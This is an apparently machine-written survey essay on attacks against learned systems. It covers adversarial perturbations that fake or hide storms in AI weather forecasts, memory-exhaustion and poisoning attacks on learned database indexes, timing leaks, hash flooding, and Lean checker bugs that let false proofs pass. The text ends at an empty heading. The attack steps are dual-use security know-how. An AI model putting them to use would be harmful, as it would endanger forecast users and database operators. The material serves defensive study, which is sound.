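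A learned model takes one long step where a physical model takes thousands of short ones, which saves much computing. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports experiments with Pangu-Weather, a learned model, and ICON, a physical one. Each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), while each ICON experiment took 2,900 with 20 km cells and 1.3 million with 2.5 km cells. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed-up from learned models at up to 10,000 to 100,000 times, although the ratio depends heavily on the hardware and the physical model.

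Besides being faster, learned models beat the best physical ones on many common measures of accuracy, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the 2025 Atlantic season, for example, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storms' paths better than the leading physical models. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used AI models, including DeepMind's, since June 2025. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted paths for 12 cyclones in the western Pacific. The average five-day error was 272 km for FuXi, a learned model, and 382 km for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physical model.

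Learned models do worse on extreme weather unlike anything in their training data. They can also produce storms that break physical laws. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes simulated hurricanes whose winds looked realistic but departed from the balance of forces that holds in mature storms, particularly near the centre.

The accuracy of learned models surprised many experts. According to one earlier estimate, forecasting from past data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that learned models do well partly because their training data leave out small, fast processes. In a physical model, errors in those processes grow quickly and spread to larger ones. A learned model can learn the average effect of small processes without simulating each one. The version of Pangu-Weather with a 24-hour time step gave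 useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with a 1-hour step. The 1-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step can add an error, which may explain part of the difference.

### An attack on GenCast

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) examines what an attacker who controlled one weather satellite could do. The target was GenCast, a Google model that refines random noise into a forecast, guided by the last two states of the atmosphere. Different noise gives different forecasts, so GenCast can produce an ensemble.

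The attacker has a copy of the model with all its parameters, and can slightly change the two starting states, X₁ and X₂. If f is the forecast two days later, the attacker looks for changes δ₁ and δ₂ that minimise

A( f(X₁ + δ₁, X₂ + δ₂) )

where A measures how far the forecast is from the one the attacker wants. To invent a storm in London, for example, A could be minus the lowest wind speed forecast anywhere in the area. For each variable, the changes must average zero over the globe and stay below a set standard deviation.

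The attack finds these changes with gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. GenCast refines each forecast in about 40 steps, too many to calculate gradients through, so Imgrund and colleagues approximated those steps with two, one at a high noise level and one at a low one. Without this approximation, the attack had about a third of its effect on rainfall.

They tested the attack on a version of GenCast with a one-degree grid, which has 65,160 points and more than 5 million values per state. They picked 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random time in 2022 for each site. Their measure was the median of five forecasts.

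The attack could increase the noise in the data by at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. About 100 satellites contribute data, so Imgrund and colleagues considered this a cautious estimate of what one satellite could do. The changes to the data may be larger than 0.25%, because independent errors combine as squares. If the limit applies to the total noise, as their detection test suggests, the changes can be about 7% as large as the background error (√(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07).

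| Forecast | Average increase at the 0.25% limit | Noise needed for an extreme forecast | Chance of detection at that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 30.7 m/s | about 0.08% | 3.07% |
| Temperature | 24.6 °C | about 0.08% | 2.96% |
| Rainfall over 12 hours | 221 mm | below 0.05% | 0.20% |

A sustained increase of 30.7 m/s is comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. The attack could also hide real events. It removed the rain from the forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans. When it hid the European heat wave of 2006, it lowered the forecast temperatures too far, to 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer, which any forecaster would question.

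The detection test checks whether the data vary more than they should. It assumes that natural errors have a constant, perfectly known variance, which favours the defender, but it still detected fewer than 3.1% of the attacks. These rates apply to the smallest changes that produce an extreme forecast. Larger changes, such as those behind the 30.7 m/s increase, would be easier to detect.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of learned weather models unless forecasters can fully trust the data sources. They want developers to test robustness as well as accuracy. They expect adversarial training to require too much computation or to make forecasts worse.

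### A second attack, on FourCastNet

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) describes an attack on another learned model, FourCastNet, again with full access to its parameters. The attack made the model's 24-hour temperature forecast resemble conditions expected after 120 hours. Designed changes altered the model's forecasts, while random noise that was larger overall barely affected them.

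This comparison makes the attack look subtler than it was. The random noise covered all 20 of the model's variables, but one version of the attack changed only the temperature near the ground. Its total change was 0.565 times the size of the noise, but it changed each altered value by about 2.5 times as much as the noise typically would. A version limited to a region around South America changed each altered value by about twice as much as the noise, but did not produce the intended temperature pattern there.

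The study gives some evidence that outsiders can reach weather systems. In 2014, attackers broke into four websites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the incident temporarily interrupted its satellite images. But interrupting data is much easier than altering millions of values in a precise pattern.

### From the grid back to the satellite

Both attacks change the finished grid that the model receives. A satellite operator controls only the satellite's own measurements, which assimilation combines with its other inputs. In the earlier temperature example, a false reading shifts the estimate by only a fifth of the reading's error. The attack also calculates its changes from the finished grid, but the operator would have to choose the false readings before that grid existed.

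Imgrund and colleagues respond that they kept the limit on noise low to allow for this. Their response addresses the objection about the size of the changes better than the one about their pattern, because nobody has shown that one satellite's data could produce the required pattern after assimilation. The attack could become easier if learned models are also used for assimilation, because an attacker could then calculate changes to the raw observations directly.

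Forecasts also change as new data arrive, so an attacker who wants a city to evacuate has to keep the false storm in the forecast until officials act. These updates make the attack harder to sustain, although they might also let the attacker spread smaller changes over a longer period.

It is more realistic to assume that the attacker has full access to the model, because many leading weather models are public. If the model were secret, an attacker might need at least 1,000 attempts, which would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours. The attacker could instead design the changes on a similar public model and hope that they also work on the secret one.

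In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) ran a small test of whether the attack transfers between learned models. They used a version of it to remove heavy rain from GenCast's forecasts, then gave the same altered data to GraphCast. The forecast rain decreased in examples from India and Brazil, but not enough in one from Japan.

### Chaos and model error

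The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small difference in its starting state can grow into a very different outcome. The attack may therefore not show a flaw in machine learning. If an atmosphere matching the altered data really would produce a hurricane, GenCast's forecast is the right answer to false data, and a physical model would make the same mistake. The forecast is the learned model's error only if such an atmosphere would not produce a hurricane.

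Selz and Craig's 2023 experiments show that sensitivity to tiny random errors is not the problem. They shrank typical errors in the starting data by a factor of 1,000 and measured how far the resulting wind forecasts diverged. In ICON, the physical model, the differences grew extremely fast at first, as the theory of the butterfly effect predicts. In Pangu, the learned model, the variance between forecasts only tripled in three days and ended up about 100,000 times too small. With errors of normal size, the two models behaved much more alike.

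Later work found the same weakness in other learned models. Selz and Craig tested six, including GenCast, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models it disappeared on a different type of processor.

Learned models therefore respond too little to tiny random changes in their input, but strongly to changes designed by an attacker. Image classifiers show a similar contrast. Designed changes also affect physical models more than random ones do, so testing a physical model with random errors cannot show whether it is safe.

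Meteorologists have searched for decades for changes to a model's input that alter its forecast, mainly to find out which observations matter most. *Maximizing simulated tropical cyclone intensity with action minimization* (2019), for example, used gradients of WRF, a physical model, to find changes that strengthen a simulated cyclone. Getting gradients from a physical model usually requires a second program, called an adjoint, which takes a lot of work to write. Neural network software calculates gradients automatically, so the same search is much easier on a learned model.

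Nobody has yet published a direct test of whether the changes that distorted GenCast's forecasts would also distort a physical model's. Ueyama and colleagues list such a test as future work. They explain that a physical model needs wind, pressure and temperature to be in balance, and that changes which upset this balance may die away quickly.

Pu and colleagues provide the closest evidence. For each of their 12 cyclones, they used FuXi to find the changes to the starting conditions, within a size limit, that would alter the five-day forecast most. They then put those changes into WRF. The changes grew faster than random ones in both models, so at least some of FuXi's weak points are also weak points of a physical model. CW3E's *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025) compared gradients from a learned model and a physical one for the storm Xynthia. According to *Explainable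 AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), in both, the main cause of the storm's growth was the same narrow band of moisture.

Other evidence suggests errors specific to GenCast. When Ueyama and colleagues used the attack to remove rain, the rain sometimes vanished without increasing nearby, which is physically unrealistic. The largest changes were high in the atmosphere, though heavy rain of this kind forms mainly lower down. They were comparing the attack with their own method, which they designed to be more realistic, and they let the attack alter only one of the two starting states. Even so, the missing rain is hard to explain as ordinary chaos.

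The size of the effect is also suspicious. In Selz and Craig's 2023 experiments, errors in forecasts of high-altitude wind were typically below 5 m/s after three days. The attack changed wind near the ground by 30.7 m/s after two days, even though its changes to the starting data were much smaller than ordinary errors. This is not proof, because a worst case at a chosen place should exceed a global average. A physical model would probably respond to some of the same changes, but much less strongly.

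### Running both models

If physical models do resist these attacks better, forecasters could compare the two kinds of forecast. Running the physical model only when the learned one predicts extreme weather would take the least computation. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this would miss a storm that an attack has hidden, because the physical model would not run after a calm forecast.

Running both models every time closes that gap, but forecasters still have to decide what to do when the two disagree. Learned models sometimes predict extreme events earlier than physical ones, so a disagreement may mean the learned model is right. Agreement does not prove the forecast is right, because both models usually start from the same assimilated data, and false data might make both forecasts wrong.

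The rule for issuing warnings determines which attack is harder. If officials issue a warning when either model predicts a hurricane, an attacker has to fool both models to hide a real hurricane but only one to fake a hurricane. If officials wait for both models to agree, the reverse is true. Missing a real hurricane is usually worse than a false alarm, which favours the first rule, but people may stop responding to warnings after several false ones.

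How much extra computing it takes to run both models depends on which one a weather service already runs. By Selz and Craig's 2023 figures, running ICON with 20 km cells and Pangu together would take 2,916 core-hours, less than 1% more than ICON alone but about 180 times as much as Pangu alone. A large forecasting centre that already runs a physical model can therefore add a learned one with almost no extra computing. A small weather service that chose a learned model because it could not afford a supercomputer would lose nearly all the savings in computing, unless it could compare its forecasts with a larger centre's physical ones.

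## Database indexes: replacing a method that already works

A database index is exact, so anyone can measure how much speed or memory a learned replacement gains or loses, whereas weather forecasters can only compare one imperfect method with another because physical models also make errors.

A database index does the same job as the index of a book. A program supplies a key, such as an order number, and the index gives the position of the matching record.

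Most databases use a B-tree, which two researchers at Boeing invented in 1970. It consists of blocks called nodes, each with a short sorted list of keys that divides the records below it into ranges. If each node has 100 branches, a search of 100 million records narrows to 1 million at the top node, 10,000 at the second, 100 at the third and one at the fourth. For N records, a lookup takes about log₁₀₀ N steps.

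When a node fills up, the program splits it in two, and it keeps every node except the top one at least half full. This guarantees that a lookup among 100 million records never takes more than five steps, whatever the keys are and whatever order they arrive in.

### Predicting a position and then checking it

A B-tree makes no use of patterns in the keys. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a million records whose keys run from 1 million to 2 million. Simple arithmetic gives the position of any key (key 1,000,009 is at position 10), but a B-tree would still run its full search.

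Real keys are less regular, so Kraska and colleagues train a model to predict the position:

predicted position = F(key) × N

F(key) is the model's estimate of the share of stored keys that are no larger than the given key. The prediction may be slightly wrong, so a short exact search corrects it.

Suppose a table holds eight records with the keys 10, 20, 30, 36, 50, 60, 76 and 80. A simple model divides the key by 10 and rounds to the nearest whole number. It gives the correct position for every key except 76, which it places at position 8 instead of 7. After training, the program runs the model on all the stored keys and notes the largest errors. The prediction is at most one too high and never too low. To find 76, the program therefore checks positions 7 and 8. To find 54, it checks positions 4 and 5, finds 36 and 50, and correctly reports that no such record exists.

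In a range query, the program has to look further if the search reaches the edge of its window. For example, the first key at or above 54 is 60, which lies just outside the two positions the program checked.

A single model can learn the overall shape of the data but is usually too imprecise to locate individual records among millions. Kraska and colleagues therefore use two stages. The first model picks one of 10,000 or more small linear models, and the chosen model predicts the record's position. The program stores the largest errors of each small model, so it searches widely only where predictions are poor.

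### How much time and memory it saves

The first attempt was far too slow. A small neural network running in ordinary machine-learning software took about 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction, while a B-tree completed an entire lookup in about 300. Kraska and colleagues then converted the trained models into compact code and compared them with a well-tuned B-tree on about 200 million keys of each type.

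| Keys | B-tree lookup | Learned lookup | B-tree size | Learned size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudes of places on a map | 265 ns | 82 ns | 13.1 MB | 1.5 MB |
| Times of requests to a website | 260 ns | 126 ns | 13.0 MB | 3.1 MB |
| Artificial, heavily skewed numbers | 263 ns | 146 ns | 12.5 MB | 3.1 MB |

The table shows the fastest learned index for each dataset. A smaller version took 0.15 MB and was still faster than the B-tree on all three. The memory saved is small compared with the data, since 200 million eight-byte keys take up 1.6 GB, but a smaller index fits more easily into the processor's fast cache.

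The gains were much smaller for text keys. On 10 million document identifiers, most of the learned versions were slower than the B-tree, and the best was only 12% faster. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020), which Kraska co-wrote, later compared three learned indexes with several well-tuned conventional ones on four real datasets. The learned indexes could outperform the others, but the tests covered only unchanging data held in memory.

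### What remains open to attack

The final search in a learned index is the kind of safeguard outside the model that Kästner recommends. If an attacker makes the model's predictions worse, the search takes longer but still returns the right record. An attacker can still target speed, memory and privacy.

*Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) traces the new risks to two causes. First, designers often tune learned components for typical data and give up worst-case guarantees that the old method had. Second, when a component adapts to data, its response times reveal information about that data. Both matter most when people who do not trust each other share a database, because one user's keys or queries can then affect everyone's service. The shared model can also learn from every user's records, even when the database's access rules stop users from reading each other's.

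### Filling a computer's memory

ALEX, a design from 2020, can accept new records, which the original learned index could not. Like a B-tree, it is a tree of nodes, but each node uses a linear formula to calculate where to go next. Each node above the bottom level has an array of pointers to the nodes below it, and several neighbouring pointers may lead to the same node.

When a bottom node becomes too full, ALEX usually splits its key range in half and divides the parent's pointers to it between the two new nodes. If the parent has only one pointer to the node, ALEX first doubles the parent's whole pointer array to create a second. Rearranging the parent's pointers would avoid this growth, but ALEX never does this because it is slow.

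Schuster and colleagues turned this shortcut into an attack:

1. The attacker picks a random place in the range of keys and inserts a run of new keys, each slightly smaller than the last.
2. The new keys keep landing in the leftmost part of one node's range, so ALEX splits that part again and again.
3. Once the spare pointers run out, every further split doubles the parent's array. Ten doublings make it 1,024 times as large.
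4. After 10,000 keys, the attacker moves to another place and starts again.

Each array can grow to 16 MB, so about 1,000 of them fill 16 GB. On a computer with 16 GB of memory, ALEX crashed within 14 seconds, after 14 million insertions. On a server with 512 GB, it crashed after 12 to 15 minutes. Ordinary insertions never took ALEX much above 10 GB. The attacker needed only a rough idea of the range of keys.

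Few databases would let one user insert a million keys a second, but the attack also works at lower rates. In *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2023) needed far fewer insertions when the database allowed duplicate keys. Identical keys always fall in the same half of a split, so splitting cannot relieve the overfull node. ALEX kept splitting and doubling anyway, and a few hundred insertions exhausted the machine's memory. Another of their attacks forced ALEX to retrain its models constantly, which cut the operations it could complete per second by a factor of up to 1,641.

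In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, Jue (2026) found much smaller effects on lookups. When the attacker's keys were already in the data before ALEX built its index, lookups were at most 3% slower, which was within measurement noise. When the attacker inserted keys into a running index, lookups became up to 2.8 times slower. Jue timed lookups only between batches of insertions, which leaves out the time spent on the insertions themselves and may explain much of the gap between 2.8 and 1,641.

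In Jue's tests, keys placed at random did about as much damage as keys chosen by inspecting ALEX's internals. An attacker therefore needs little skill, and heavy use by honest customers might also slow the index. Jue compared ALEX with a conventional B-tree only in the first test, so the 2.8 figure does not measure how much worse ALEX is than a B-tree after the same insertions.

### An optimal fit that extra keys can spoil

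The PGM-index, also from 2020, was designed to keep worst-case guarantees. It approximates the positions of the keys with straight-line segments. Each segment must predict the position of every key it covers to within a fixed error ε, so the final search covers only a small window. For a given ε, the construction method uses the fewest possible segments, which keeps the index small. The search engine Manticore Search and the database Infinity both use the PGM-index.

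*Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, September 2026) shows how to increase the number of segments by data poisoning. The attacker knows all the existing keys and adds new ones before the program builds the index. The table shows four of the paper's datasets, with ε set to 128 and one poison key for every ten real keys.

| Dataset | Segments before | Segments after | Index size after | Conventional B+-tree after |
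|---|---|---|---|---|
| User IDs (YCSB) | 663 | 79,800 | 1.2 MB | 15.6 MB |
| Longitudes | 13,700 | 92,400 | 1.4 MB | 15.6 MB |
| Amzn | 268,000 | 670,000 | 10.5 MB | 62.3 MB |
| Face | 256,000 | 374,000 | 5.9 MB | 15.6 MB |

The number of segments rose 120-fold for the user IDs but only about 1.5-fold for Face. The B+-tree, a common version of the B-tree, grew by about 10% on every dataset, in line with the number of extra keys.

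A small example shows why an optimal fit can be fragile. One straight line gives the exact positions of the ten keys 100, 110, 120 and so on up to 190. Adding 101, 102, 103, 104 and 105 moves key 110 from position 2 to position 7, and every later key also moves up by five. The positions now climb steeply at first and then slowly, so no single line fits them well. Even the best line is off by 2.2 positions for some keys. If ε is 1, the index now needs two segments.

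The segments are placed optimally both before and after the poisoning. Poisoning raises the minimum number of segments needed, so placing the segments differently would not help. A defender would have to allow larger errors or use something more flexible than straight lines.

The same reasoning explains why the increases differ so much. When keys are far enough apart, a run of 2ε + 1 poison keys, or 257 here, can reduce a segment to a single real key. The attacker had 20 million poison keys for the user IDs, enough for about 78,000 such runs. The attack added about 79,000 segments each to the user IDs and the longitudes. The user IDs had started with only 663 segments, each covering about 300,000 keys on average, so their relative increase was much larger. An attack can therefore cause the largest relative increase in data that a learned index compresses best.

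For each dataset, Sato and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the number of segments that any attack with the same number of keys could produce. The limit was never more than 1.92 times the number their own attack produced. An operator could use this calculation to decide in advance how much memory to reserve.

Large ratios can make the damage sound worse than it was. A newer design called PGM++ grew 35,770-fold on the user IDs, but only from about 50 bytes to 1.7 MB. Even after the attack, the PGM-index was 13 times smaller than the B+-tree on the user IDs and 5.9 times smaller on Amzn. Lookups in the PGM-index slowed by at most 22%, but this removed most of its speed advantage. It had been clearly faster than the B+-tree on some of the six real datasets, and after the attack the two took similar times on all six.

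The attacker in these tests knew every key in the database and could add 10% more before the index was built. Few outsiders could do either. Calculating the poison keys also took between 1 and 15 hours. However, the attacker did not need to know ε exactly, because keys designed for the wrong value still did substantial damage.

### What response times reveal

An attacker can also learn about other people's data without slowing anything down. Schuster and colleagues tested this on BAO, a learned query optimiser. An optimiser determines how a database carries out a request. To list the customers in Leeds who bought a bicycle, the database could start with everyone in Leeds or with everyone who bought a bicycle. Both plans give the same list, but one may take much longer.

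BAO learns from recent queries which plans are fast, so a query often runs faster if somebody has run it recently. An attacker with an account can submit the same query and time it. With BAO's learning switched off, the difference in time almost disappeared. A bank employee might use this attack to find out whether colleagues have been investigating a particular company.

Schuster and colleagues simulated the attack on 167 complicated queries, with BAO learning from the last 100 queries it had received. The attacker had a copy of the data and had already timed each query under every plan. For about a quarter of the target queries, the attacker was right more than 90% of the time when concluding that somebody had run the query, but detected only about 24% of the cases in which somebody had.

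The PGM-index also leaks, despite its worst-case guarantees. Schuster and colleagues stored two artificial datasets of the same size, one that straight lines fit well and one that they fit badly. The attacker could look up only 100 keys of their own. With ε at 128, these lookups averaged 271 nanoseconds in the badly fitting dataset and 219 in the other, because the badly fitting one needed a taller index. A B-tree took about 185 nanoseconds for both, once the researchers rebuilt the index between lookups to remove processor cache effects.

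This experiment only distinguished two very different datasets, on a machine where the researchers could measure nanoseconds. Over the internet, network delay would ordinarily vary by much more than 50 nanoseconds, so an attacker would need a great many measurements. The leak from BAO is more practical to exploit because complicated queries can differ by several seconds in running time.

Leaks of this kind existed before learned databases. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, which also adapts to what its users do, and researchers have long used cache timings to extract secrets. Learned components bring the same problem to more software.

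### Hash flooding and its cure

Conventional data structures can also be fast on average and very slow at worst. A hash table stores records in numbered buckets, and a formula called a hash function calculates each record's bucket from its key. If the keys spread evenly, each bucket holds only a few records and a lookup takes about the same time however large the table is. If every key goes into one bucket, the program has to search through all the records.

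Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, caused this deliberately. They found 46 short strings that left the hash function of the programming language Perl in its starting state. Joining any three gave another string with the same hash value, so the 46 strings yielded 46³, or 97,336, keys for a single bucket. Inserting 100,000 such keys takes about 5 billion comparisons, because the program compares each new key with all the earlier ones. Perl took almost two hours to do a job that normally took two seconds.

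They also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. They used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides, and after six minutes Bro was missing up to 71% of the traffic. These programs contained no learned model. Their designers, like ALEX's, had accepted a bad worst case because it almost never occurs by chance.

The cure is to choose the hash function at random and keep the choice secret. One suitable family of functions for numerical keys is

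bucket = ((a × key + b) mod p) mod m

where m is the number of buckets and p is a prime number larger than any key. The program picks a and b at random when it starts. For any two different keys, the chance that they share a bucket is then at most about 1 in m. An attacker who does not know a and b cannot prepare a set of colliding keys in advance.

The guarantee is still an average, but over the program's random choices instead of typical inputs. An attacker who chooses all the keys in advance, without knowing a and b, therefore cannot make the average worse. Crosby and Wallach found that these functions could be about as fast as ordinary ones. Several programming languages later adopted hash functions with secret keys, although researchers were still presenting new hash-flooding attacks in 2011.

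### Whether learned indexes have a similar cure

A secret hash function works because the order of the keys doesn't matter in a hash table, but a learned index depends on that order. Scrambling the keys would make every dataset look evenly spread and easy to predict, but neighbouring keys would no longer be stored together. The database would then have to search the whole table to find all orders from last week.

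Exact code can still prevent the worst failures. Kraska and colleagues proposed a hybrid index that replaces any model with a B-tree if the model's largest error exceeds a limit. If an attacker spoiled every model, the index would become an ordinary B-tree, with the usual guarantee on lookups. The researchers designed the hybrid index for data that do not change, so an index that accepts insertions would also need a quick and safe way to make the switch. ALEX's crash also involves conventional code, which decides when to double an array. A programmer could make that code rebuild the node or switch to a B-tree instead.

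These measures protect the guarantee, but an attacker can still force an index back to the performance of a B-tree, in which case the operator will have trained the models for nothing. Sato and colleagues considered adding the worst poison keys to the index in advance, as dummy entries, but this would make the index as large as a successful attack would. Removing unusual keys does not help much either, because the most damaging poison keys are right beside real keys.

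Detecting suspicious users is also difficult. Schuster and colleagues suggest that ALEX could block anyone whose insertions cause too many splits. But an index usually has no information about which user sent a key, and an attacker could insert keys more slowly or open a second account.

Making every response take as long as the slowest one would stop timing from leaking private information, but the learned component would then save no time. Differential privacy might limit the leak, but Schuster and colleagues knew of no work that had tried it on learned systems and could not say how much it would reduce performance.

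A more reliable defence is to build a separate learned index and optimiser for each customer, so that one customer's data and queries never affect another's model. This would use more memory, and each optimiser would have fewer past queries to learn from.

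## Proofs and programs: learned search with an exact check

A learned index still finds the right record when its model is wrong, because an exact search corrects the prediction. The same approach works for much harder problems if a program can check whether an answer is right. A learned system proposes answers, and a small exact program accepts or rejects them.

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. Someone factoring 8,051 by trial division would try the primes in order, from 2 up to 83, the 23rd. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, whether the factors came from a neural network or a guess.

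An exact check makes even a very unreliable model useful. If 1% of a model's attempts are right, it needs about 100 attempts on average to find a right answer. The checker discards the wrong ones, so they take time but never reach the user. An attacker who interferes with the model can slow it down or stop it from finding anything, but cannot get a wrong answer past a correct checker.

### What Lean's kernel checks

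Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. Leonardo de Moura started it in 2013. A proof on paper usually skips steps that the reader can fill in, but a proof in Lean has to include or generate every step. A small program called the kernel then checks them all. It has only a few thousand lines of code, according to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*

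Suppose h is a proof that P implies Q, and p is a proof of P. Lean combines them as "h p", which is a proof of Q. The kernel checks that p proves exactly the statement h requires, and rejects the step if p proves anything else. A long proof contains a huge number of such steps, and the kernel can check each one without representing the overall argument.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1,

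ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i² = −1 and a is called the real part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have a real part of exactly ½. If true, this would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his note, in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far too much for anyone to read.

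Lean's users certified it as correct the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had confirmed. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of formal mathematics.)

1. Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

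The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, which is a plain list of definitions and steps, rather than on the Lean source files, which can run programs while they compile and could interfere with the check if malicious. The exported proof filled 62 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a checker called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64.

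### What people still have to confirm

Computers can do everything on that list except the first item. The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is short. It covers every complex number s that meets three conditions:

- ζ(s) = 0
- s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later number in that sequence
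- s is not 1

Every such s must have real part ½. The last condition is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

A small mistake in the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could make the proof worthless. If someone accidentally limited the statement to numbers with a real part above 1, it would be easy to prove, because mathematicians already know that the zeta function has no zeros there. The kernel would accept the proof, but the Riemann hypothesis would still be open.

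*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so Alpöge and Claude did not choose it to suit their argument. A careful reader also has to check the definitions the statement uses, such as Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but does not have to read the 17 million lines to be confident that the theorem is true. Sutherland confirmed that the Mathlib files used in the check were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

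People may have to write very little of a formal proof themselves. In August 2026 Claude worked for eleven days on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

### Errors in the checker

A proof also depends on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the Riemann proof uses only the three standard ones.

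Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why this list matters. The security firm found that Lean could give two different results when a program requested a piece of text at an impossibly distant position. By Lean's logical definition, the result was empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A short "proof" used both results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

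Lean displayed the false theorem as proved, but the axioms it listed for the theorem included an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with a version of Lean that had this bug, but the proof does not use the extra axiom, so the bug cannot have affected it.

The kernel can have bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found in July 2026 with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reported a fix for a worse one, which let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even through the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. The checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Independent checkers therefore protect very well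 against accidents, but less well against an attacker who has studied all of them.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, responded to these bugs by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and people still have to trust the hardware and whatever checked the proof. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked.

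### The same theorem in 76,000 lines

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a much shorter version of the Riemann proof, also written by Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese news report, describes an earlier attempt by volunteers to delete everything the final theorem did not use, which removed only about 8% of the code. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified and repackaged it, and replaced some parts with new arguments.

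Such a drastic rewrite would normally be risky, but the theorem's statement had not changed, so the same checks could show whether the new proof was valid. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition after a five-hour run. Retraining a neural network can change answers that used to be right, and developers have no comparable check for it.

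The shorter proof is still hard to understand. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page explanation with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it states in ordinary mathematical terms without fully proving. The checks show that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians still have to work out why.

### Learning to write the program, then shipping only the program

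Developers can use a learned system in the same way to write software. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for faster routines for sorting very short lists. It produced short sequences of machine instructions, which programmers added to a widely used C++ library. Five different numbers can be arranged in only 120 orders, so a test can check a routine on every one. The finished routines run without a neural network.

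Most programs accept far too many inputs to test in this way. A file of only 100 bytes has about 10²⁴¹ possible contents. A proof can cover them all, and de Moura describes an experiment with zlib, a compression library that is part of countless products. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that, at every compression level and for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

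decompress( compress(data) ) = data

The size limit is only there because it made the proof easier for Claude to finish.

This theorem is useful but does not completely specify a compression program. Two programs that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the equation without compressing anything. The ordinary tests and further theorems about the file format have to cover what the equation leaves out.

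AI systems can also write proofs about code that is already in use. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI systems prove that it meets a mathematical specification. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot get an invalid proof accepted. But a proof about the translated code applies to the original only if the translation is faithful, so users must also trust the translation tools.

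### Ordinary bugs with ordinary fixes

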